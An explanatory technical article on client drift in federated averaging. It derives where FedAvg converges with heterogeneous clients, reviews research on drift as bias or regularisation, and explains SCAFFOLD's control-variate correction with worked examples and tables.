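# Client drift in federated averaging, its correction by SCAFFOLD, and whether drift regularises the model

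## What are federated averaging, client drift and implicit regularisation?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays spread over many machines, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or sensors. Each client uses its own data to compute a change to a shared model, and a central server combines the changes without ever receiving the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind applications such as next-word prediction on phone keyboards, where the training text is whatever people type, including passwords.

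Each client runs ordinary gradient descent. A loss f(x) measures how badly a model with parameters x does on the training data, and its gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, using the update x ← x − η∇f(x), where η is the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient on a large dataset takes a lot of computation, so practitioners usually estimate it from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). There are N clients, client i has a loss f_i on its own data, and the global loss f is the mean of the f_i.

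### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. With every client taking part, one round looks like this:

```
server sends the current model x to all N clients
each client i, in parallel:
    y_i = x
    repeat K times:
        g   = gradient of f_i at y_i, on a random batch of client i's data
        y_i = y_i − η g
    client i sends y_i back to the server
server sets x = (y_1 + y_2 + ... + y_N) / N
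```

The original version samples a random fraction of the clients each round, weights each returned model by the number of examples its client trained on, and measures local work in passes over the data instead of steps. The simplified form omits these details but keeps the part that causes drift.

If K = 1 and each client uses all its data, the average of the returned models is x − η∇f(x), which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the global loss. McMahan and colleagues call this special case FedSGD. With K = 2, the average generally no longer matches gradient descent on the global loss, because client i computes its second gradient at x − η∇f_i(x), a point it reached using only its own data, while the other clients compute theirs at different points.

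FedAvg takes extra local steps because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less and phones that join only while charging on unmetered wi-fi, perhaps for a few rounds a day. Computation on a small local dataset is negligible by comparison. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FedSGD needed 626 rounds to bring a small convolutional network to 99% test accuracy, while FedAvg with 300 local steps per round needed 20. In a larger test on next-word prediction, with social-network posts from over 500,000 authors, FedAvg reduced the number of rounds from 820 to 35.

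Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on different samples of 600 digits and averaged each pair's parameters. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either of the two networks. FedAvg matches the second case because every client begins each round from the same x.

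### Heterogeneity and client drift

Those 20 rounds came from data that the experimenters had shuffled evenly over the clients. Real clients hold different kinds of data, and these differences are called heterogeneity. To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so that most clients saw only two digits. On this data, FedSGD took 483 rounds to reach 99%. The best FedAvg setting took 173, a speed-up of 2.8 times, compared with 35 times on the shuffled data. One setting, with five full-batch local steps per round, took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as FedSGD.

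Most later experiments use a split whose skew can be adjusted. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions, with a concentration parameter α. All clients get the same mix as α grows without limit, and each client holds a single class as α approaches 0. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg's accuracy fell as α shrank. With five of 100 clients reporting per round, it dropped to around 35%, compared with 86% for the same kind of network trained centrally. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, classes an α of 0.1 or less as extreme label skew but cautions that equal values of α do not make two datasets equally hard. Clients can also differ in ways that class counts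 don't capture, for instance when each one holds a different person's handwriting.

Optimisation theory needs a number for this, and the usual one compares gradients. Gradient dissimilarity is the mean squared distance between each client's gradient and the global gradient at the same model:

V(x) = (1/N) Σ_i ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖²

Convergence proofs typically assume a bound on V(x). In *SCAFFOLD*, Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2020) assume that the mean of ‖∇f_i(x)‖² never exceeds G² + B²‖∇f(x)‖² for some constants G and B. Since the mean of ‖∇f_i(x)‖² equals ‖∇f(x)‖² + V(x), setting B = 1 turns the assumption into V(x) ≤ G².

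V(x) need not be zero at the global optimum. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, point out that client gradients there can be large and cancel. They use two clients with one-parameter losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2. The global optimum is x = 0, where the first client's gradient is −1 and the second's is +1, and V(x) = 1 everywhere. A client that starts at the optimum and trains only on its own loss will move away from it.

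Client drift is the movement of each client's model toward that client's own optimum during local training. The term goes back to Karimireddy and colleagues. If two clients start at x = 0 and take K = 10 local steps with η = 0.1, one reaches 0.65 and the other −0.65, each on the way to its own optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift persists even when clients use full-batch gradients and all of them take part in every round, so it differs from the noise of random batches, which larger batches would average away. Their algorithm, SCAFFOLD, adds a correction to every local step to cancel the drift.

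Client drift refers to both the movement of the local models and the error this movement leaves in their average. The models can move without causing an error. In Sun and Tao's example, the local models 0.65 and −0.65 average to 0, the right answer, because the two losses have the same curvature. If one loss had a steeper curve, the movements would not cancel.

Sharpness, a standard measure of curvature, is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. It gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. A minimum with low sharpness is flat, so the parameters can shift a little without raising the loss much. For the one-parameter loss hx²/2, the sharpness is h, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so training diverges once h exceeds 2/η. For federated training, *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD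 in Federated Optimization* (Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) distinguishes global sharpness, that of the averaged model on all clients' data at the end of a round, from local sharpness, the average over the local models on their own data during the round.

### Regularisation, explicit and implicit

Drift could still improve the model, because the goal is a low loss on new data rather than a low training loss. Sun and Tao bound the expected excess of the loss on new data over its lowest possible value by the sum of two parts. The generalisation gap is the amount by which the trained model's loss on new data exceeds its training loss. Suboptimality is the amount by which its training loss exceeds the lowest possible training loss. Drift can increase suboptimality, but the model improves if drift reduces the generalisation gap by more.

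Regularisation is anything that shrinks the gap between training and test performance, often while raising the training loss. Explicit regularisation adds a term to the loss. The most common example, weight decay, adds (λ/2)‖x‖², so that every step also pulls the parameters slightly towards zero. Implicit regularisation has a similar effect without an added term. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, trace it to choices of architecture or algorithm that change the updates or the solution they reach, such as stopping early or training on small batches.

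Selection matters because large networks usually have many possible solutions. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes the common situation in which every candidate network can reach zero training error, so any further gain has to come from reducing overfitting. In federated learning, interpolation means that a single model fits every client's training data perfectly.

The learning rate can affect which of several perfect fits gradient descent reaches, even when the loss does not favour any of them. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed this with a model that predicts y as the product abx. With one data point at x = y = 1, the loss is (1 − ab)²/2, and every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. Some of these fits are sharper than others. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a perfect fit is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at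 (2, 0.5). When Barrett and Dherin ran gradient descent from the same starting point with different learning rates, small rates led to a nearby solution, while larger ones took a longer path to a flatter solution, with smaller a² + b². They traced the preference for flatter solutions to the finite size of the steps, which makes gradient descent behave as if the loss contained a small extra penalty on large gradients. The penalty is zero at every perfect fit, so it affects which solution gradient descent reaches only by changing the path.

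In experiments, flat minima tend to have lower test error, so researchers care which minimum an algorithm finds. This is a correlation, and lower sharpness alone does not mean a model is better.

A regulariser, unlike something that merely speeds up training, should change which model training reaches, and the new model should do better on test data even when the alternative is trained for as long as it needs. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) give the standard argument for ordinary SGD in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The learning rate with the best test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss, so faster optimisation cannot explain the gain in accuracy. They then added the suspected penalty to the loss, trained with a small learning rate, and recovered the gain. Rudoler and colleagues generalise this check by removing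 the ingredient thought to regularise, adding the estimated penalty in its place, retraining, and seeing whether training reaches the same model.

The suggestion that federated averaging regularises dates from the paper that introduced the algorithm. In its MNIST experiments, FedSGD reached 99.22% test accuracy after 1,200 rounds and had not improved by round 6,000, while FedAvg reached 99.44% after 300. McMahan and colleagues conjectured that averaging models has a benefit like that of dropout, which switches off random units of a network during training. FedSGD's long plateau shows that FedAvg did not just reach the same accuracy sooner. But the gap is only 22 of the 10,000 test images, and the FedAvg clients trained on batches of 10 images while the FedSGD clients used all their data at once. Small batches are known to regularise by themselves, so the comparison does not show that averaging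 caused the gain.

### Two intuitions and the baselines they need

There are two opposed views of drift. The first treats drift as an error to be removed. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that it forces FedAvg to use smaller steps and so slows convergence. Lim, Kim and Moon, in *Convergence Analysis of Federated Learning Methods Using Backward Error Analysis*, find that FedAvg carries a hidden extra term on heterogeneous data, but that this term hampers it. In the second view, local steps add noise or restraint that keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. Some evidence fits the second view better. Khandelwal and colleagues report that SCAFFOLD, despite its guarantees, does not usually beat FedAvg on deep networks, and Sun and Tao collect vision experiments in which a smaller discrepancy between clients came with lower accuracy.

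A good deal of the support for the second view comes from a setting without heterogeneity. FedAvg also goes by the name local SGD, especially in data centres, where the clients are processors that all draw from the same training set. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Why (and When) Does Local SGD Generalize Better Than SGD?*, found that extra local steps raise test accuracy there, provided the learning rate is small and training is long. Their explanation rests on a "stronger drift term", and here the vocabulary is a trap. They model training as a stochastic differential equation, an equation for a path with random jitter, of which the textbook form for SGD is

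dX = −∇f(X) dt + √(η/B) Σ(X)^(1/2) dW

where B is the batch size, Σ the covariance of the gradient noise and W a random walk in continuous time. Mathematicians call the dt part the drift and the dW part the diffusion. This SDE drift term exists for a single machine with no clients at all, and a stronger one has no bearing on whether clients with different data wander apart.

Any claim that local steps regularise also needs a baseline for comparison. Four are in common use, and they give different results even on Sun and Tao's two quadratic clients. With both clients starting at x = 1, and η = 0.1 and K = 10 as before, one round of FedAvg takes the average to 0.349. The table gives the result of running each baseline on the global loss instead.

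| Baseline | What replaces the round | Ends at |
|---|---|---|
| K central steps | K gradient steps of size η on f | 0.349 |
| One large step | a single step, x − Kη∇f(x) | 0 |
| Continuous gradient flow | the smooth path dx/dt = −∇f(x), for time Kη | 0.368 |
| Central SGD | K steps of size η on random batches of the pooled data | 0.349 on average |

The optimum is 0. In one round of training, FedAvg stops well short of where one large step would land, but goes slightly further than gradient flow. It ends at exactly the same point as K central steps, even though the clients' gradients differ at every point.

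The literature uses all four. FedSGD takes a single step per round, though McMahan and colleagues tuned its learning rate separately. Gu and colleagues compare with parallel SGD, a form of central SGD in which the processors average their gradients at every step. Barrett and Dherin and Smith and colleagues compare with gradient flow because the bias they study comes from taking finite steps, and comparing gradient descent with itself would show none. For client drift, the closest match is K central steps, or central SGD when the batches are random, because these keep the step size and number of steps the same and change only whose gradient the model follows.

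## Where does federated averaging end up when clients' data differ?

Drift cancelled in Sun and Tao's example only because the two losses had the same curvature. For quadratic losses with different curvatures, a few lines of algebra give the exact point where the average settles.

### The resting point of two unequal clients

Let client i have the one-parameter loss f_i(x) = a_i(x − c_i)²/2, with its minimum at c_i and curvature a_i. The gradient is a_i(x − c_i), so each local step multiplies the distance to c_i by 1 − ηa_i, and K steps multiply it by (1 − ηa_i)^K. A client that starts the round at x therefore covers a fraction

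P_i = 1 − (1 − ηa_i)^K

of the way to its own optimum and returns x + P_i(c_i − x). The server averages these and gets x + (1/N) Σ_i P_i(c_i − x). A fixed point is a model that one full round leaves unchanged, so the sum has to be zero there. The global optimum x* is where the client gradients sum to zero instead:

FedAvg's fixed point = Σ_i P_i c_i / Σ_i P_i

x* = Σ_i a_i c_i / Σ_i a_i

The minimum of the global loss and the point where FedAvg settles are both weighted averages of the clients' optima. The global minimum weights each client by its curvature a_i, while FedAvg weights it by P_i, the fraction of the distance to its own optimum that it covers in a round. The two averages agree when clients take one local step per round (K = 1), because then P_i = ηa_i and the common factor η cancels when the weights are normalised.

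For example, suppose two clients have f_1 = x²/2 and f_2 = 4(x − 1)²/2, with η = 0.1. The first has its optimum at 0 and curvature 1, the second has its optimum at 1 and curvature 4, and the global optimum is 4/5 = 0.8.

| Local steps K | P_1 | P_2 | P_2 / P_1 | FedAvg settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 3.4 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 0.693 |
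| 10 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.604 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.501 |

The second client's loss is steep, so its model gets close to 1 within a few steps and then hardly moves. The first client's model keeps moving towards 0 until the round ends. Extra local steps therefore mostly increase the first client's influence on the average, and as K grows FedAvg approaches 0.5, the plain mean of the two optima.

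More rounds would not help. If training starts at the optimum, 0.8, one round with K = 10 moves the model to 0.639, and later rounds take it to 0.604. The global loss there is 0.248, compared with 0.2 at the optimum.

Patel, Glasgow and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning*, derive the same formula for models with many parameters, where client i's Hessian replaces a_i. They also show that as K grows, FedAvg's fixed point moves to the mean of the clients' optima if η shrinks more slowly than 1/(KL), where L is the largest curvature of any client's loss. If η shrinks faster than that, the fixed point returns to the true optimum, because the local steps together amount to one small step.

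### The loss that federated averaging minimises

FedAvg's fixed point is also the exact minimum of a different loss. In *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020), Charles and Konečný show that on quadratic losses a whole round of FedAvg equals a single gradient step on what they call a surrogate loss. In one dimension, client i's surrogate is

f̃_i(x) = (P_i/η)(x − c_i)²/2

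The function f̃_i has the same minimum as f_i, but its curvature is P_i/η instead of a_i. One gradient step of size η on the mean of the f̃_i gives x + (1/N) Σ_i P_i(c_i − x), the same result as the round worked out above. With random batches, the two are equal on average.

The client learning rate and the number of local steps determine the surrogate loss that FedAvg minimises, and so the point it converges to. The server can treat the average client update as a gradient and apply momentum or an adaptive optimiser to it, but this mainly changes how fast FedAvg converges.

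The learning rate also has to suit each client separately. Charles and Konečný give an example with two clients whose curvatures are 1 and 2 and whose optima are 1 and 1/2, each taking two local steps. The true optimum is 2/3, and FedAvg's fixed point misses it by η/(3(6 − 5η)), which grows without limit as η approaches 1.2. The average loss that FedAvg effectively minimises is still convex up to that point. But once η exceeds 1, each local step takes the second client further from its own minimum, which gives it a negative weight in the average.

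### Faster convergence to a less accurate point

The condition number κ of a loss is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. Gradient descent is slow when κ is high, because a learning rate small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest one. With the best fixed learning rate, each step multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

Local steps reduce the condition number κ. Suppose a model has two parameters and every client's loss has curvature 4 in one and 1 in the other, so the global loss has κ = 4. With η = 0.1 and K = 10, the ratio of the surrogate's curvatures is P_2/P_1 from the table, about 1.5. The error then shrinks by a factor of 0.21 per round instead of 0.6, provided the server's learning rate is tuned too. Reducing the distance to the minimum a thousandfold takes 5 rounds instead of 14.

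In this case FedAvg gains speed without losing accuracy. Every client has the same curvatures, so FedAvg's fixed point is the true optimum wherever the clients' optima are. The speed comes from evening out curvature between directions. When curvature differs between clients, the same process evens out that difference too, and FedAvg loses accuracy, as in the table. In real data, curvature will usually differ both between directions and between clients.

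Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, turn this into a bound. Let κ_0 be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature over all the clients' losses, κ the same ratio after local steps have compressed it, and C the radius of a ball containing every client's optimum. The distance between the surrogate's minimum and the true one is at most

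8C(√κ_0 − √κ)/(√κ_0 + √κ)

and in one dimension 2C can replace 8C. For the two clients in the table with K = 10, this gives 0.236, and the actual distance is 0.196. The more the local steps reduce κ, the further the destination can move. Charles and Konečný therefore reject the usual account, in which drift harms convergence. In theirs, drift makes convergence faster, but to a worse point.

Charles and Konečný describe the lower condition number as "implicit regularization", but here the phrase does not mean better results on new data. A condition number governs how quickly training reaches a minimum, and their theorems compare the result with the minimum of the training loss. Each of their losses also has a single minimum, so drift cannot lead to a different, equally good solution and can only move the model away from the best fit to the training data.

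The move can also make the model worse on new data. Suppose the two optima in the example are noisy estimates of one true value, and each client fitted its estimate by least squares to the same number of examples, with equally noisy labels. The variance of each estimate is then proportional to 1/a_i, and weighting by a_i gives the lowest variance of any weighted average. FedAvg's weights at K = 10 give a variance 24% higher. Drift might still help in other settings, but lower condition numbers are not evidence that it does.

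Each choice of η and K gives a particular speed and accuracy, and Charles and Konečný compare algorithms by plotting all the combinations each can reach. FedProx, a popular variant of FedAvg, adds a penalty that keeps each local model close to the one the server sent out. In every setting they examined, FedProx's curve was a subset of FedAvg's, so a well-tuned FedAvg could match it. Adding momentum on the server did improve the curve. When they trained a convolutional network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer, with 50 local steps per round and tuned learning rates, momentum again improved convergence and the penalty made little or no difference.

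Mitra, Jaafar and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Convergence in Federated Learning*, call the same problem a speed-accuracy conflict and show that it also affects FedNova, which rescales client updates when some clients take more local steps than others. These methods converge quickly with a constant learning rate, but possibly to the wrong point. Shrinking the learning rate leads them to the right point but slows convergence.

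### The lower bound and smaller steps

How slowly FedAvg converges to the right point depends on how much the clients disagree. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a lower bound in terms of G, the constant that limits gradient dissimilarity. For any G and any μ, there are client losses with curvature at least μ on which FedAvg's excess loss after R rounds is at least of order

G²/(μR²)

The bound holds for any K of 2 or more, even without batch noise. Making the excess loss 100 times smaller therefore takes about ten times as many rounds, whereas gradient descent on such losses needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each 100-fold reduction. The bound does not depend on K, so on these losses more local work cannot make up for fewer rounds.

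The quadratic formula shows where the square comes from. Let g_i be client i's gradient at the global optimum. When ηK is small, expanding P_i gives

fixed point − x* ≈ ((K − 1)η/2) × mean(a_i g_i) / mean(a_i)

The error in the model is proportional to η, so the excess loss is proportional to η². But η cannot be too small, because the model has to get from its starting point to the fixed point in R rounds, which requires ηK to be at least about 1/(μR). With ηK at this minimum, the excess loss falls like 1/R².

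Shrinking η is the simplest remedy, but it slows convergence. In the example, with K = 10 and η = 0.1, each round closes 82% of the remaining distance to the fixed point, 0.604. With η = 0.01 the fixed point is 0.778, much closer to 0.8, but each round closes only 22% of the distance. With η = 0.001 the fixed point is 0.798 and each round closes 2.5%. A larger server learning rate can recover some of the speed, and Karimireddy and colleagues obtain better rates for FedAvg by combining small local steps with a large server step. As η approaches zero, though, this combination becomes FedSGD, and the improvement in the condition number disappears.

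Training can instead begin with large local steps and end with small ones. Charles and Konečný (2020) prove that if the client and server learning rates both fall in proportion to 1/t, where t counts rounds, the expected squared distance to the true optimum also falls like 1/t. Some decay is necessary because a constant η leaves the error in place. Patel and colleagues analyse a more abrupt schedule that runs FedAvg until it is about as close to the optimum as its fixed point allows, then switches to one global gradient step per round to remove the remaining bias. SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step, so η need not shrink to remove the bias.

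### When drift cancels

The client gradients at the optimum average to zero, so the term mean(a_i g_i) in the approximate formula is the covariance between the clients' curvatures and their gradients. To this approximation, drift moves the fixed point only to the extent that clients with higher curvature tend to pull one way and those with lower curvature the other.

Adding two clients to the original pair shows this. The third client has curvature 1 and its optimum at 1.6, and the fourth has curvature 4 and its optimum at 0.6. The global optimum is still 0.8, and gradient dissimilarity there is still 0.64. But each client's pull is now cancelled by an equal and opposite pull from a client of the same curvature, so FedAvg settles at 0.8 for any K. A convergence bound that uses only gradient dissimilarity gives the same result for both cases.

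*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022) makes this central to its explanation of why FedAvg works as well as it does. It proposes a different measure of heterogeneity, the average drift at the optimum, written ρ. Every client starts at x* and takes K local steps with exact gradients, and ρ is the distance from x* to the average of the resulting models, divided by ηK. In the two-client example with K = 10, the local models move from 0.8 to 0.279 and 0.999. Their average is 0.639, which is 0.161 from x*, and since ηK = 1, ρ is about 0.16. With the four clients, ρ is 0.

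The usual proofs replace ρ² with a larger quantity, the mean of the clients' squared gradient biases. A client's gradient bias is the difference between its gradient at the start of the round and its average gradient over the local steps. In the two-client example this mean is 0.22, while ρ² is 0.026. The mean is larger because squaring each client's bias before averaging prevents opposite biases from cancelling.

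Wang and colleagues give a plausible case where ρ vanishes. Every client's labels are the same linear function of its inputs plus random noise, but the inputs are distributed differently across clients. A client's curvature depends on its inputs, and its gradient at the true model comes from the label noise, which is independent of the inputs. The covariance between the two therefore goes to zero as the number of clients grows, even if gradient dissimilarity is arbitrarily large. In this limit FedAvg converges to the true model, and with a suitable η it converges faster with more local steps.

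They then measured ρ on real data, using FEMNIST and a next-word prediction task built from Stack Overflow posts. For each task, they trained a model with mini-batch SGD to an approximate optimum, then ran local steps on the clients from there. As K increased, ρ² stayed near zero while the mean squared bias slowly rose. They also checked points along FedAvg's path on FEMNIST. At rounds 50 and 100, the mean squared bias was about ten times the square of the average bias, and both levelled off as K increased instead of growing with K² as the standard bound assumes.

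For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction, the squared distance to the optimum is provably at most the sum of a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, terms from batch noise, and a multiple of ρ². If ρ is close to zero, heterogeneous clients are as easy to train on as identical ones.

The measurements are good evidence that drift cancels on data from many real users, which covers a lot of federated learning. They do not cover artificial splits in which each client sees only a few classes, and Wang and colleagues accept that heterogeneity slows FedAvg on such splits. A small ρ also does not always mean a small error, because the definition divides by ηK. In the two-client example with K = 50, ρ falls to 0.06 even though FedAvg settles at 0.501, further from the optimum than before. The theorem excludes this case by requiring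 η ≤ 1/(μK), so ρ is a reliable guide only when the local steps are few or small enough.

### Does a small average drift explain why local steps help?

Patel and several co-authors replied to Wang and colleagues in a 2023 workshop paper, and then at length in the 2024 paper. They argue that a small ρ can show that heterogeneity does little harm at the optimum, but not that local steps reach the optimum in fewer rounds than a simpler baseline, mini-batch SGD. In mini-batch SGD, each client computes all K gradients at the shared model and the server takes one large step.

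Their example has two clients and a model with two parameters. The first client's loss is L(x_1 − x_1*)²/2 and the second's is L(x_2 − x_2*)²/2. Both clients have zero gradient at x*, so neither moves when it starts there, and ρ = 0. If training starts at the origin, each client corrects only the parameter its loss depends on, and the server then averages its model with one in which that parameter has not moved. Even with infinitely many local steps, each round only halves the distance to x*. A single gradient step on the global loss with learning rate 2/L would reach x*.

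Doubling the server's update would also fix this example, so Patel and colleagues constructed harder quadratic losses. On these, for any K and any client and server learning rates, FedAvg's excess loss after R rounds is at least of order LD²/R, where D bounds the distance from the starting point to the optimum. Mini-batch SGD without batch noise has a guaranteed excess loss of at most the same order. The clients share an optimum in these examples, so ρ is 0. A small ρ is therefore not enough to prove that FedAvg beats mini-batch SGD on convex losses.

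The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Wang and colleagues require every client's loss to be strongly convex. If such clients share an optimum, each could find it alone by training for long enough, so local steps are bound to help. In Patel and colleagues' example, each client's data determines only part of the solution, so no client can find all of it alone. This seems closer to why people use federated learning, and a large neural network trained on one client's small dataset will also have a loss that is flat in many directions. Still, Patel and colleagues' worst-case result shows only that ρ ≈ 0 is not enough to explain FedAvg's success, not that real tasks resemble the hard examples.

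Patel and colleagues proposed that the missing condition concerns second derivatives. In their hard examples, the clients' Hessians differ greatly, and they conjectured that FedAvg beats mini-batch SGD when the Hessians are similar and the clients nearly share an optimum. Let τ bound the difference between client Hessians, and let ζ measure how far apart the clients' optima are. For strongly convex quadratics, they show that FedAvg's fixed point lies within a constant times ζτ/(Lμ) of the true optimum, so the error vanishes if either the Hessians or the optima agree. In linear regression, τ reflects differences in the clients' inputs and ζ reflects differences in the relationship between inputs and labels, so FedAvg can tolerate a large difference in one if the other is small.

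The older assumption, that gradient dissimilarity stays below a fixed limit at every model, allowed proofs that FedAvg beats mini-batch SGD. But Patel and colleagues point out that quadratic losses can satisfy it only if all clients have the same Hessian. The two clients in the table violate it because the gap between their gradients grows without limit as x moves away from the optimum.

Patel's group has since proved the conjecture, first for strongly convex losses in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, and then for general convex losses in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?* (2026), by Patel, Stich and colleagues. Both proofs use the consensus error, which is the mean squared distance between the local models and their average during a round. In the 2026 proof, the consensus error is at most of order η²K² times the largest gradient dissimilarity along the average model's path, plus a term for batch noise.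 That dissimilarity is at most 2τ² times the squared distance to the optimum, plus 2ζ², where ζ² now bounds the dissimilarity only at the optimum. The distance to the optimum depends in turn on the consensus error. When η is small enough, these bounds can be combined to show that the clients' models stay close together, without any assumption about models that training never reaches.

Without batch noise, the resulting bound on the excess loss is of order

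LD²/(KR) + (Lτ²)^(1/3) D²/R^(2/3) + (Lζ²D⁴)^(1/3)/R^(2/3)

Local steps make the first term K times smaller than mini-batch SGD's LD²/R, while heterogeneity adds the other two terms. FedAvg does better than mini-batch SGD when K is large, τ is below about L/√R and ζ is below about LD/√R. The limits on τ and ζ become stricter as training goes on. The Hessians may differ by about a tenth of L with 100 rounds, but only by about a hundredth with 10,000. This agrees with the advice to use local steps early and reduce them later.

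The same paper's lower bound shows that clients still need similar gradients even when their Hessians are similar. Its example starts from a loss with curvature L/2 to the left of zero and L to the right, and adds ζx to one client's loss and −ζx to the other's. The two clients have the same curvature at every model, so τ = 0, and the global optimum is 0. But the first client can drift left into the flatter region as far as −2ζ/L, while the second drifts right and stops at ζ/L. With many local steps the average settles at −ζ/(2L). Equal curvatures guarantee that drift cancels for quadratic losses, but when the curvature changes from one model to another, as it does in a neural network, clients with identical Hessians can still pull the average away from the optimum.

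## How does SCAFFOLD cancel the drift?

SCAFFOLD (stochastic controlled averaging) changes the direction of the local steps so that each client moves toward the global optimum instead of its own. It does this without shrinking the learning rate.

### The ideal local step and its approximation

If communication were unlimited, client i would update its local model y with the global gradient, y ← y − η∇f(y). With exact gradients, all clients would follow the same path from x, and a round would equal K steps of centralised gradient descent on the global loss. But ∇f(y) is the mean of all N clients' gradients at y, so the clients would have to communicate before every step.

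Client i can always compute its own gradient. It lacks only the difference between the global gradient and its own, ∇f(y) − ∇f_i(y). Karimireddy and colleagues estimate that difference from gradients that clients computed earlier. Each client keeps a vector c_i that approximates its usual gradient, and the server keeps c, the mean of all the c_i. The local step becomes

y ← y − η(g_i(y) − c_i + c)

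where g_i(y) is client i's gradient at y on a random batch. The vectors c_i and c are control variates. The term comes from Monte Carlo simulation, where subtracting a related quantity with a known average makes an estimate less noisy. Here, subtracting c_i removes the part of the gradient that is peculiar to client i, and adding c puts the average over clients in its place.

Suppose the clients all compute exact gradients at the same model y. Client i's corrected gradient then differs from the global gradient by

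(∇f_i(y) − c_i) − mean over j of (∇f_j(y) − c_j)

Subtracting the mean from a set of vectors never increases their mean square, so SCAFFOLD's mean squared error over clients is at most the mean of ‖∇f_i(y) − c_i‖². This bound depends only on how out of date the control variates c_i are. If the losses are smooth, meaning that a gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves, a gradient from the previous round is still nearly right when the model has moved little since. The model moves less as training converges, so SCAFFOLD's error shrinks. The corresponding error for FedAvg is the gradient dissimilarity V(y), which can stay large however long training runs.

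### One round of SCAFFOLD

```
the server stores x and c, client i stores c_i, and all control variates start at 0
server picks S of the N clients at random and sends them x and c
each picked client i, in parallel:
    y_i = x
    repeat K times:
        g   = gradient of f_i at y_i, on a random batch of client i's data
        y_i = y_i − η (g − c_i + c)
    new c_i = gradient of f_i at x                (Option I)
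           or c_i − c + (x − y_i) / (Kη)          (Option II)
    client i sends back y_i − x and the change in c_i
server sets x = x + η_g × (mean of the S changes y_i − x)
server sets c = c + (sum of the S changes in c_i) / N
```

The control variates start at zero, so the first round with all clients is ordinary FedAvg. Keeping them at zero would give FedAvg in every round.

Option I computes the client's gradient at the server model x, which takes an extra pass over the local data. Option II reuses the gradients from the local steps, and the new control variate is their average. The client moves from x to y_i by subtracting η times the sum of K corrected gradients, so (x − y_i)/(Kη) is the mean of g − c_i + c over the K steps. Adding c_i − c leaves the mean of g. Karimireddy and colleagues say that Option I can be more stable, depending on the application, but they used Option II in all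 their experiments.

The server has its own step size, η_g. With η_g = 1 it takes the plain average of the local models, and a larger value moves x further in the same direction. When the server updates c, it divides by N even though only S clients reported. This keeps c equal to the mean of all N control variates, including the old ones of clients that did not take part in the round.

The correction increases communication and memory use. FedAvg sends one model-sized vector in each direction per client per round, while SCAFFOLD sends two. Zhang, Hu and Johansson (2023) identify this as a drawback in *Composite Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data* and design a correction that needs only one. Mishchenko, Malinovsky and colleagues (2022) note in *ProxSkip* that SCAFFOLD also needs only one when every client takes part in every round and uses Option II. The new c is then the change in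 the server model divided by −Kηη_g, so a client can compute it from two successive models. This fails with client sampling, because c also contains the control variates of absent clients.

Each client must also store its control variate c_i between rounds. A phone that joins training only once never uses the c_i it computed. If it joins late, its c_i is still zero, so it adds the average gradient c without subtracting an estimate of its own gradient. The method therefore suits a few dozen hospitals that take part regularly better than millions of phones that take part only occasionally.

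### The two-client example again

The two clients have losses f_1 = x²/2 and f_2 = 4(x − 1)²/2, with η = 0.1 and K = 10. The global optimum is 0.8, but FedAvg settles at 0.604. In the table, FedAvg and SCAFFOLD both start at x = 0 and use exact gradients, with both clients participating in every round and η_g = 1. SCAFFOLD updates its control variates with Option II.

| After round | FedAvg x | SCAFFOLD x | c_1 | c_2 | c |
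|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0 | −0.994 | −0.497 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.685 | 0.497 | −0.873 | −0.188 |
| 3 | 0.601 | 0.757 | 0.685 | −0.828 | −0.071 |
| 4 | 0.604 | 0.784 | 0.757 | −0.811 | −0.027 |
| Limit | 0.604 | 0.800 | 0.800 | −0.800 | 0 |

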